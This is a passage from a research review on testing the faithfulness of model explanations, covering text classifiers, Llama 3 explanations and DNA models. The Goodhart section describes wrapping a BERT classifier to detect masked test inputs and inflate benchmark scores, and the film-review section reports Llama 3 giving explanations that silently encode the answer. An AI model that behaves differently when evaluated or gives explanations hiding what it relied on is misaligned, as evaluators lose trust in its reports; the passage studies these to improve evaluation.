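$$\text{STRIPE-X}(e) = \text{EVAL-X}(e) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\big]$$

The mutual information I measures how much the method's choice of positions tells you about the label once you know the shown values. It averages zero exactly when the explanation is not encoding. For the encoding explanation in the table it is about 0.10, so the penalty is about 2.0 with the weight α = 20 that Puli and colleagues use.

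An explanation that isn't encoding can't score below the value for guessing from the label frequencies alone, which is −0.69 for two equally common labels. A lower score is a sign of encoding if the estimates are accurate. Both parts of the score come from trained models, and errors in either can falsely suggest encoding or hide a real case. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough weight α ranks any given encoding explanation below any given one that isn't encoding, but fainter encoding requires a larger α. With α fixed at 20, a method that encodes only rarely could still score well.

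STRIPE-X is better for detecting encoding than for choosing the most useful explanation. It ranks "always c" above the explanation that shows the relevant bit, although c alone gives no information about the label. A reader who knows there is a hidden switch might reasonably prefer to see the relevant bit.

### A language model explaining film reviews

Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X to test explanations written by the language model Llama 3. Each review described a day with one adjective and a film with another, then ended with a switch, either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model for the review's sentiment and the words that mattered, and told it to include every word it had based its selection on.

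In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the movie "hollow". The model selected only "hollow" when the review had the plain ending and only "resplendent" when it had the reversing ending. In more than 70% of the data, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69.

The pair of reviews is convincing evidence of encoding even without the score. Only the ending changed, and the selected word changed with it, so the model must have used the ending to choose the word. Anyone can repeat this check by editing words that an explanation leaves out and seeing whether the selection changes. A change doesn't always mean that the selection encodes the label, because the choice might depend on something unrelated to the label, but here the sentiment changed too. The reviews were artificial, and the experiment involved one model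 and one prompt, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary reviews.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

A masking score can also give a false impression because of the model rather than the explanation. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores while leaving predictions and explanations on ordinary texts almost unchanged. They wrapped a BERT classifier in a program that works in two steps:

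1. A second BERT model, the case detector, decides whether the input is an ordinary text, the marked tokens alone or the text without them. For the two kinds of altered input, it also identifies the class that the explanation was for.
2. For an ordinary text, the program returns the classifier's normal output. For the marked tokens alone, it gives the explained class a probability of 1. For the text without them, it gives that class a probability of 0.

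A review with all its praise removed is easy to recognise. The detector correctly identified 99% of ordinary texts, so the classifier's F1 score hardly changed. The table shows how comprehensiveness changed in three cases, each with the top 10% of tokens marked.

| Dataset | Explanation | Original classifier | Wrapped classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 |
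| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | Random tokens | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Random tokens scored better with the wrapped classifier than LIME did with the original one, at 0.31 on MultiRC. Sufficiency improved less on film reviews, because the original classifier was already confident given only the marked tokens.

The new scores are correct in the sense that removing the marked tokens does make the wrapped classifier's output collapse, but the collapse comes from a rule that never applies to ordinary reviews. Such a rule is possible because training on ordinary text leaves a model's response to masked text largely undetermined, which is what Hase and colleagues objected to. The trick requires control of the model, so it doesn't affect researchers comparing explanations of someone else's fixed classifier. It matters when developers report masking scores for their own models, or train a model to improve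 those scores.

#### Gaming EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X. Their first method selects the words in a review that are most typical, in the training data, of the class the classifier predicted. The evaluator's accuracy was 83.7% with ten words and reached 92.5% with longer explanations, matching the classifier's accuracy on full reviews. The method uses nothing from the classifier except its prediction, so the explanations can't show which words the classifier relied on.

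Their other method searches for words that make the evaluator output the desired class. It needs no access to the real evaluator, because anyone with the training data can train similar models as substitutes. With four substitutes voting, explanations of 50 or more words kept the evaluator's accuracy within 10% of the classifier's, which Hsia and colleagues count as escaping detection.

These results don't contradict the proof about EVAL-X. The proof concerns the best possible log probability from a perfect evaluator, whereas Hsia and colleagues measured a trained evaluator's accuracy and how well it ranked the reviews. In the three-bit example, the encoding explanation gives the evaluator the same 90% accuracy as all three bits would, although the evaluator's probability is 0.7 instead of 0.9. The first method Hsia and colleagues tested also shows words that are evidence for the class, so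 a high EVAL-X score is partly deserved, but it doesn't measure faithfulness to the classifier.

### Leaving out the evidence against

Common methods such as LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients by default do a milder version of showing only the words typical of one class. They compute scores for a chosen class, so tokens that support the class rank high and tokens that count against it rank low. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call such methods class-dependent and give the example of a discharge note containing the phrase "denies chest pain". The full note might indicate a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital, but an explanation that leaves out "denies" might make the chance appear to be 80%.

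The severity of this problem depends on where the chosen class comes from. If the method receives the true label, the top-ranked tokens can predict that label better than the full input does, which would be impossible without a leak. If it receives the model's predicted class, the explanation is a function of the input alone, and Jethani and colleagues prove that it can't predict the label better than the full input on average. It can still make the predicted class look too likely in individual cases. For example, a doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of a note could miss evidence against the predicted class.

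Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent methods on heart signals, retinal images and hospital discharge notes. They trained their evaluator on randomly masked inputs, as EVAL-X does. On all three datasets, many of the methods, when given the true label, produced explanations that predicted it better than the full input did. An imperfect evaluator could cause some of this excess. To estimate how much, they used SHAP-KL, a version of SHAP that favours tokens whose presence keeps all the class probabilities close to the original. SHAP-KL never receives the true label, so any excess in its results must come from the evaluator. That excess was small, so most of the effect in the other methods was probably leakage.

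When LIME and SHAP explained the predicted class, the advantage of considering all the classes was less clear. On the discharge notes, the only text dataset, LIME scored −0.614 and SHAP-KL −0.618, with overlapping confidence intervals. Evaluators should therefore always withhold the true label, but the evidence for replacing LIME or SHAP is weaker. A class-specific explanation is also the right choice when the question is about the same class for every input, such as which parts of a sequence make a protein more likely to bind.

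### Learned masks on DNA

Learned masks come from a network that has read the whole sequence, so they could encode the answer. The risk is greatest when that network is trained together with the one that makes the predictions. Ellinson and colleagues studied this with artificial data of 11 numbers, in which the sign of the last number determined which others affected the label. INVASE and L2X, which train both networks together and replace hidden values with zero, marked the last number as important only about 51% and 58% of the time.

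The figure for INVASE is close to what Ellinson and colleagues predict. The networks can learn to hide the switch whenever it is positive, so that a zero means "positive". They then need to show it only half the time, with no loss of accuracy. Hide&Seek, the method Ellinson and colleagues propose, replaces hidden values with random draws from the data, which makes such a code much harder to learn. It typically found the switch every time.

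Their proof that this prevents leakage assumes that each value is either fully shown or fully replaced, and that replacements depend on the values still visible. In practice, Hide&Seek blends each value with a random one drawn independently. That worked on their data, but in DNA a blend of A and G is not a letter, so it would reveal that something had been hidden. The scrambler networks of Linder and colleagues avoid this by drawing whole letters.

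Berman and colleagues explained a frozen DNA classifier that hadn't been trained to read masks, so it couldn't learn a code together with the Explainer. This limits the risk considerably. But the Explainer trained on the classifier's responses, so it could still discover patterns of mask values that push the classifier towards the right answer.

An explanation might give away the answer through partial mask values. The mask scales each token's output vector before the classifier averages them, so the Explainer controls how much each token counts. Suppose 100 tokens point towards bacteria and 150 towards viruses. Equal weights favour viruses, but giving the 150 tokens half weight favours bacteria, even though no token is fully masked. The near-perfect accuracy with partial masks and the large drop after rounding would fit this account, but they would equally fit the simpler one that the down-weighted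 tokens still supply useful evidence.

The choice of segments can also leak the answer, even with rounding. The Explainer can show the stretches that resemble one class and hide those that resemble others, as a class-dependent method does. Classifying the segments separately prevents the gaps between them from encoding the answer, but it doesn't prevent this selection. The leak would be most serious if Berman and colleagues used the true label to pick the mask for each test sequence. The clearest sign of leakage would be higher accuracy with the masks than on whole sequences. This never happened, but it doesn't happen with the encoding explanation in the three-bit example either, so its absence doesn't rule out leakage.

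A comparison of two new evaluators would show whether the choice of segments carries extra information:

1. For each sequence, take the rounded mask for the class that the frozen classifier predicts.
2. Train one evaluator to predict the classifier's output from segments chosen by a mask made for a different sequence. That choice says nothing about the sequence, so there is no code to learn.
3. Train another evaluator, with the same design and amount of data, on segments chosen by each sequence's own mask. It can learn any code that exists.
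4. Test both on new sequences with their own masks, and compare the average log probabilities.

With perfect evaluators, the two scores would be equal if the masks weren't encoding. In the three-bit example, where the masks do encode, the scores would be −0.44 and −0.33. Real evaluators might give slightly different scores even without encoding, because one of them was trained on the kind of segments used in the test. Researchers could estimate this effect on artificial DNA with a planted switch, where one motif determines which of two others sets the class. They could tell which masks are encoding by looking at them, since an encoding mask would show the deciding motif but hide the switch.

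Partial masks need a separate test, because they hide nothing completely and the formal definition doesn't cover them. Researchers could apply masks made for bacterial and viral sequences to the same shuffled DNA. If the frozen classifier classified it as bacterial more often under the bacterial masks than under the viral ones, the mask values alone would be revealing the class. The wrong-class test that Stalder and colleagues ran on photographs could detect mask values tailored to a particular sequence, such as a virus mask that changes the prediction for bacterial DNA to virus.

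## Do the tests agree, and which should be trusted?

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) scores four explanations of why a text classifier labelled "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as favourable. LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency but first on another measure, the share of top-ranked words one has to remove before the predicted class changes. The explanation that scores each word by the effect of deleting it ranked first on sufficiency and last on the other measure. Someone who ran only one of these tests would not have seen that the ranking depended on the choice of test.

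### What genomics papers report

Most papers in genomics don't run into this problem, because they use one explanation method and check it in one way. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li measured how common this is by searching the abstracts of papers published between 2010 and 2025 and having a language model extract the evaluation practices from 3,575 full texts. One of them checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model on 98% of the entries.

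Of the papers reviewed, 86% used a single explanation method. Nearly half relied on judging the explanations by eye, and only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested them in the laboratory. Most papers showed one to three examples that matched known biology, typically without stating how many others the researchers had looked at. If a method finds the right motif in 30% of sequences, a researcher who looks at ten will, on average, have three successes to show.

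The search was broad, which may have affected these figures. It included any paper whose abstract mentioned an attention mechanism, a protein and deep learning, so some of the papers may have used attention only to improve predictions, not to explain them. The hand check tested the extraction and would not have removed such papers.

### An audit of five explanation methods

To find out what people can miss when they look at only a few good examples, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three DNA models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) to predict where five transcription factors bind. They chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases with strong motifs. SP1 binds in GC-rich DNA and TBP in AT-rich DNA, so a model might predict their binding from base composition alone. GATA1 has a short motif that varies from site to site.

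They explained the predictions with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, in silico mutagenesis and the categorical Jacobian. The categorical Jacobian measures how changing one letter affects the model's predictions for letters elsewhere in the sequence.

#### Agreement between the methods

The highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.37, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME. The correlation between integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian was −0.02. Some disagreement with the categorical Jacobian is unsurprising, because it describes the model's predictions of the DNA sequence itself, whereas the other methods explain the binding prediction.

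These correlations also overstate the disagreement, because they cover every position and most positions in a DNA sequence are background. If two methods rank the same 20 letters of a 200-letter sequence highest, in the same order, and rank the other 180 at random, their expected rank correlation is only 0.27.

Comparing just the 20 highest-scoring positions avoids this problem. The overlap, which is the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in either, was largest for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, at 0.49. These two methods therefore shared about 13 of their 20 positions, since 13/27 is 0.48. That is more than half, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as agreement on fewer than half of the important positions. The other pairs of methods shared fewer positions.

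#### Masking

For the deletion test, Zhou and colleagues replaced letters with the unknown nucleotide N, starting with the highest-ranked. On CTCF sequences, the ranking from in silico mutagenesis lowered the output of Nucleotide Transformer v3 fastest, while the rankings from DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian lowered it most slowly. But for most of the five proteins, integrated gradients had the best areas under both the deletion and insertion curves. The best method therefore depended on the protein and on whether the comparison used the start of the curve or the whole area under it.

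For SP1 and TBP, every method had a deletion area close to 1, meaning that the model's output stayed high almost regardless of which positions were masked. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that no method reliably found the features behind the predictions. But if the model classifies a fully masked sequence (all Ns) as bound, no ranking can bring the curve down. The output for that sequence or the area for a random ranking would show whether this is the case. Zhou and colleagues recommend random baselines in their guidelines but report none for these curves.

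#### Known binding sites

They then took the stretch as long as the protein's motif that had the highest total score, and measured how much of it overlapped a binding site in the UniBind database. The table gives the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3.

| Protein | Accuracy of the model | Overlap with the annotated site |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 95.0% | Median above 0.5 for every method |
| GATA1 | 94.1% | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4, near 0 for the categorical Jacobian |
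| MAX | 88.5% | Medians of 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 87.2% | Close to 0 for the vast majority of sequences |
| TBP | 85.3% | Close to 0 for the vast majority of sequences |

The nearly total failure on SP1 and TBP doesn't show that the explanations were wrong. The model was about 85% accurate on these proteins, so it was using some information in the sequences. Zhou and colleagues matched the negative sequences to the positive ones by length and chromosome, but don't mention matching base composition. If they didn't match it, a model could recognise many SP1 sequences by GC content alone, as with the promoters that Kurth and colleagues studied, and a faithful explanation of that model would miss the annotated site.

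Zhou and colleagues suspect that base composition confounds the explanations. The overlap score can't show whether composition distorted the explanations or the model relied on it, but two experiments could. The first shuffles each sequence while preserving the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs. If the output stays high, the model relies on composition. The second replaces only the annotated site with neutral DNA. If the output falls sharply and the explanations still miss the site, the explanations are wrong.

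### One model, three measures, three winners

Measures can conflict even when the evaluator knows the model completely. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four inputs, each either present or absent. The output is 20 when all four are present, and removing input 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two inputs present, the output is 1 for inputs 1 and 2, 7 for inputs 2 and 3, 6 for inputs 3 and 4, and 5 for inputs 1 and 4. Dividing every output by 20 would turn them into probabilities without changing the rankings.

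The table compares three explanations. Infidelity tests the removal of one input at a time, and the other two measures use the two highest-scoring inputs.

| Explanation | Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
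| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For explanation A, keeping inputs 1 and 2 gives an output of 1, so the sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. Removing them leaves inputs 3 and 4, with an output of 6, so the comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14.

Each measure ranks a different explanation first, and each ranking has a valid basis. Explanation A gives the exact effect of removing each input alone. Of the three marked pairs, B's produces the highest output when kept by itself, and C's lowers the output most when removed. Neither unusual inputs nor measurement error causes the disagreement.

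Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices in every measure: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response, and how to combine the results.

| Measure | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after each of a range of changes | Squared error of the forecast fall in output | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of features replaced | The fall in output, paired with the total score of the replaced features | Correlation |
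| Comprehensiveness | The input without the marked tokens | A large fall is good | None, as there is one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The marked tokens alone | A small fall is good | None, as there is one comparison |

#### Letting the purpose decide

On their view, all these measures share the idea that a faithful explanation is a true claim about the model's behaviour. But a set of marked tokens can be read as more than one claim, as the example of the two motif copies showed, and we have to justify our choice of reading by the purpose of the explanation. It would then be a mistake to look for a measure that is the most accurate for every purpose.

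Their main example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, which must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by their Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only together. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed problems. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

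The goal of helping applicants is a reason against using the Shapley ranking here, but it doesn't settle which ranking to use instead. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so a ranking by individual effects would attribute the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking should replace the Shapley ranking.

I find no fault in their counterexample, but the approach carries a practical risk.

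A developer could try several measures, keep the one with the best result and then describe a purpose that fits it. Choosing the purpose and the measure before running any tests would prevent this.

### Testing the tests

Other researchers test the measures themselves to see which work best. Chan and colleagues, for example, conclude that evaluators should always use comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

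#### Consistency from one input to the next

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their checks from psychological testing. They treated each of 10,000 small photographs as a judge that ranks several explanation methods, and asked how well the judges agreed. Their statistic was Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance agreement. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value for any measure was 0.48.

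A measure this inconsistent is a poor guide to whether a single explanation is good. It may still give a stable average over thousands of images, and different methods may really suit different images.

The order of deletion had a larger effect. When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input and SHAP did well. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, which should keep the output high, the ranking reversed. An edge detector, which never uses the model, was then among the best. It gives low scores to patches of uniform colour, and deleting those does little harm to most pictures. In text, a method that always gave punctuation the lowest scores might do well for the same reason.

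The study covers one image network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that measures can be unreliable. They also point out that a consistent measure can still measure the wrong thing.

#### Telling explanations from random scores

Chan and colleagues tested six measures on text. They define the diagnosticity of a measure F as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations, u and v:

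$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so the output of existing methods was compared with random scores, which were assumed to be less faithful. The table gives averages over three datasets, with 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset.

| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average runs of the model |
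|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (whether the output rises as more important tokens are added) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between token scores and the output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of tokens to remove before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top token changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

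The last measure does badly because removing one word rarely changes the class. Most pairs therefore end in a tie, which counts as a failure.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency clearly take little compute and do better than chance, but the case for ranking them first is weaker. Chan and colleagues prove that the error in their estimate is smaller than ε, the chance that a method's explanation is no better than random scores. They assume that ε is small but don't measure it. One of their methods, averaging the components of each token's gradient, found only about 40% of the planted tokens in one of the BERT tests by Bastings and colleagues. If ε were 5%, the error could be larger than the gap between comprehensiveness and monotonicity. Another of their methods scores each word by the effect of deleting it, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures, so using it to evaluate comprehensiveness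 is partly circular.

The results also depend on the setup. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of only 0.39 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.35 for sufficiency. Soft versions, which also account for the sizes of the attributions, reached 0.53 and 0.46. The measures still ranked different explanation methods best.

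Telling an explanation from random scores is an easy test, and a measure that passes it may still be unable to tell a good explanation from a mediocre one. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models instead of random scores, and extends diagnosticity to explanations written in words. Editing a model, like planting a signal, gives researchers some control over what its answer depends on.

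#### Small and large disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that no one can validate a measure without importance labels, but that researchers can still look for failures. They disturb the input or the network's weights and recompute the measure. It should hardly change if the disturbance is too small to alter the predicted class, but should change clearly and get worse if the disturbance is large enough to do so. Their summary score averages four such checks and runs from 0 to 1.

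On ImageNet photographs, a deletion test scored 0.70 and faithfulness correlation 0.48. None of the ten measures tested came close to 1, partly because one of the four checks that make up the score is an average p-value. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, the average p-value is about 0.5, so even an excellent measure would typically score no more than about 0.88.

The requirement that scores get worse after a large disturbance to the weights is also questionable, because the explanation then describes the disturbed network, and a faithful explanation of that network deserves a good score. The check for small disturbances is more useful. Someone evaluating a DNA model could run it by changing a few background letters without changing the prediction.

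### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Another way to choose between explanations is by their mathematical properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on this strategy for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model sums a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

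The theorem is about what happens to the output when one feature changes within a limited range around its present value. For example, someone may want to know whether the output rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of interest.
- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are.

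Under these assumptions, any rule for choosing between two answers on the basis of the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the worst-case probability of being right when the first answer is true, and sensitivity is that probability when the second is true. A coin toss gives one half for both, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

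Two models that each take a single feature, x, show why. In both, the baseline is x = 0 and the present value is x = 1. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, since both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the present value. Yet increasing x slightly from its present value raises the first output and lowers the second.

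Trained networks may not be the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all of them. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

The theorem shows that attribution methods with two particular properties can fail to answer particular questions. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as proving that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once. The theorem applies less directly to sequences. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a nucleotide has only four, and replacing A with G is not a small change.

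Most attribution methods still describe linear models correctly, and the gradient still shows how the output responds to very small changes. One can also test a model directly by running it. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to 10 continuous features, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. For a single nucleotide, three runs are enough to determine this completely. Bilodeau and colleagues mainly advise defining the question concretely and then testing it.

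Scoring groups of features is another option. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature can't represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while group scores can. This gives some theoretical support for scoring a phrase such as "not bad" as one unit.

### Proposed reporting rules

Zhou and colleagues propose seven guidelines, which they sort by the effort required.

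| Effort | What to do |
|---|---|
| Low | Use at least three explanation methods of different kinds and report how far they agree |
| Low | Compare the scores with random scores and, for sequences, with explanations of shuffled sequences |
| Low | Define numerical criteria before looking at the explanations |
| Low | Report results for all test sequences, and say how any pictured examples were chosen |
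| Moderate | Run masking tests and report them relative to random masking |
| Moderate | Repeat the tests for different confidence levels, base compositions and types of sequence |
| High | Choose laboratory targets at random across the range of scores, register them in advance, include controls and report failures |

Most of this takes little effort and would have exposed several of the problems described in this section. The exception is the rule in their suggested workflow that researchers should stop if the methods strongly disagree. In their own audit, the average correlations were below 0.4 for every pair of methods, yet all five methods located CTCF sites reasonably well. Following the rule strictly would have ended that analysis. It is better to treat low agreement as a reason to find out which positions the methods disagree about and whether they measure the same thing.

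Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It is based on five choices that can determine a score: what it means for a feature to be absent, what baseline to use, what path to follow from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through the network. Shanklin and colleagues complement this checklist with a proposal for documenting the test rather than the explanation. They ask evaluators to report and justify the comparison, assessment and aggregation behind a faithfulness score.

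Zhou and colleagues also answer five objections to stricter rules:

- **Some methods have theoretical guarantees.** They reply that the guarantees concern mathematical properties, such as scores adding up to the right total, and methods with such guarantees still disagree.
- **Biologists can judge explanations by eye.** People tend to notice the cases that match their expectations, and an explanation can match known biology without reflecting the model.
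- **An accurate model must have learned real biology.** It may have learned GC content or another shortcut.
- **General benchmarks already exist.** Most don't test for problems specific to DNA, such as finding a short motif in a long sequence.
- **Laboratory experiments are the real test.** They are too expensive to cover more than a few predictions, and testing only the most promising ones hides the failures.

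These replies are mostly convincing, but Zhou and colleagues go too far in calling predictive accuracy and explanation quality orthogonal. DNABERT-2 was only 58.7% accurate on MAX, and we shouldn't expect any explanation method to find much biology in a model that had learned so little.

### Choosing tests for two tasks

#### A filter for toxic comments

Suppose a website removes comments that a classifier labels toxic. It highlights words to show users what caused the removal, so that they can rewrite the comment. The highlights imply that changing these words would get the comment accepted.

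1. The main measure should be the share of removed comments that the classifier accepts after someone replaces the highlighted words with neutral ones. The baseline is the same number of randomly chosen words. Reporting the result for deletion as well would show whether it depends on the replacement.
2. Some comments contain two insults, either of which is enough for removal. Highlighting one would not help the user, so the developers should search for separate sufficient subsets and highlight them all.
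3. To choose between explanation methods, the developers could plant pairs of words in the training data, retrain the classifier and see which methods find both words. They should make this choice on different comments from those used for the final result.
4. Finally, they should give some users the highlights and others only the decision, and count how many attempts each group needs to write an acceptable comment.

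Sufficiency matters less here because users don't need to know whether the highlighted words would be toxic by themselves. Overlap with human highlights could even be misleading, since users most need help when the classifier flags something a person would not.

#### Choosing stretches of DNA to mutate

A laboratory has a model that predicts SP1 binding and wants to mutate a few short stretches of a 500-letter sequence. It needs to know which stretches the model relies on and whether the model is right about them.

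1. The researchers should first run the shuffling test described above on some bound sequences. If the model still predicts binding, they should retrain it with negative sequences of matching GC content before explaining anything.
2. They can then test the stretches directly. Windows of 10 letters, starting every five letters, give 99 windows. With 20 random replacements for each, this takes 1,980 runs of the model, and no attribution method is necessary. The researchers should discard replacements that create known motifs, and also mutate pairs of high-scoring windows in case the sequence contains two copies of a site.
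3. For 100,000 sequences, the same procedure would take 198 million runs. An attribution method may then be worthwhile, provided that its top-scoring windows match the direct results on a random sample of sequences much better than randomly chosen windows do.
4. Repeating the analysis on networks trained from other seeds would show which stretches matter only to one network. Overlap with annotated SP1 sites belongs in a separate report, next to the overlap expected by chance.
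5. For the experiment itself, the researchers should choose windows with high, middling and low scores and register the list in advance. If they mutated only the highest-scoring windows, they could not discover that the low-scoring ones matter just as much in the cell.
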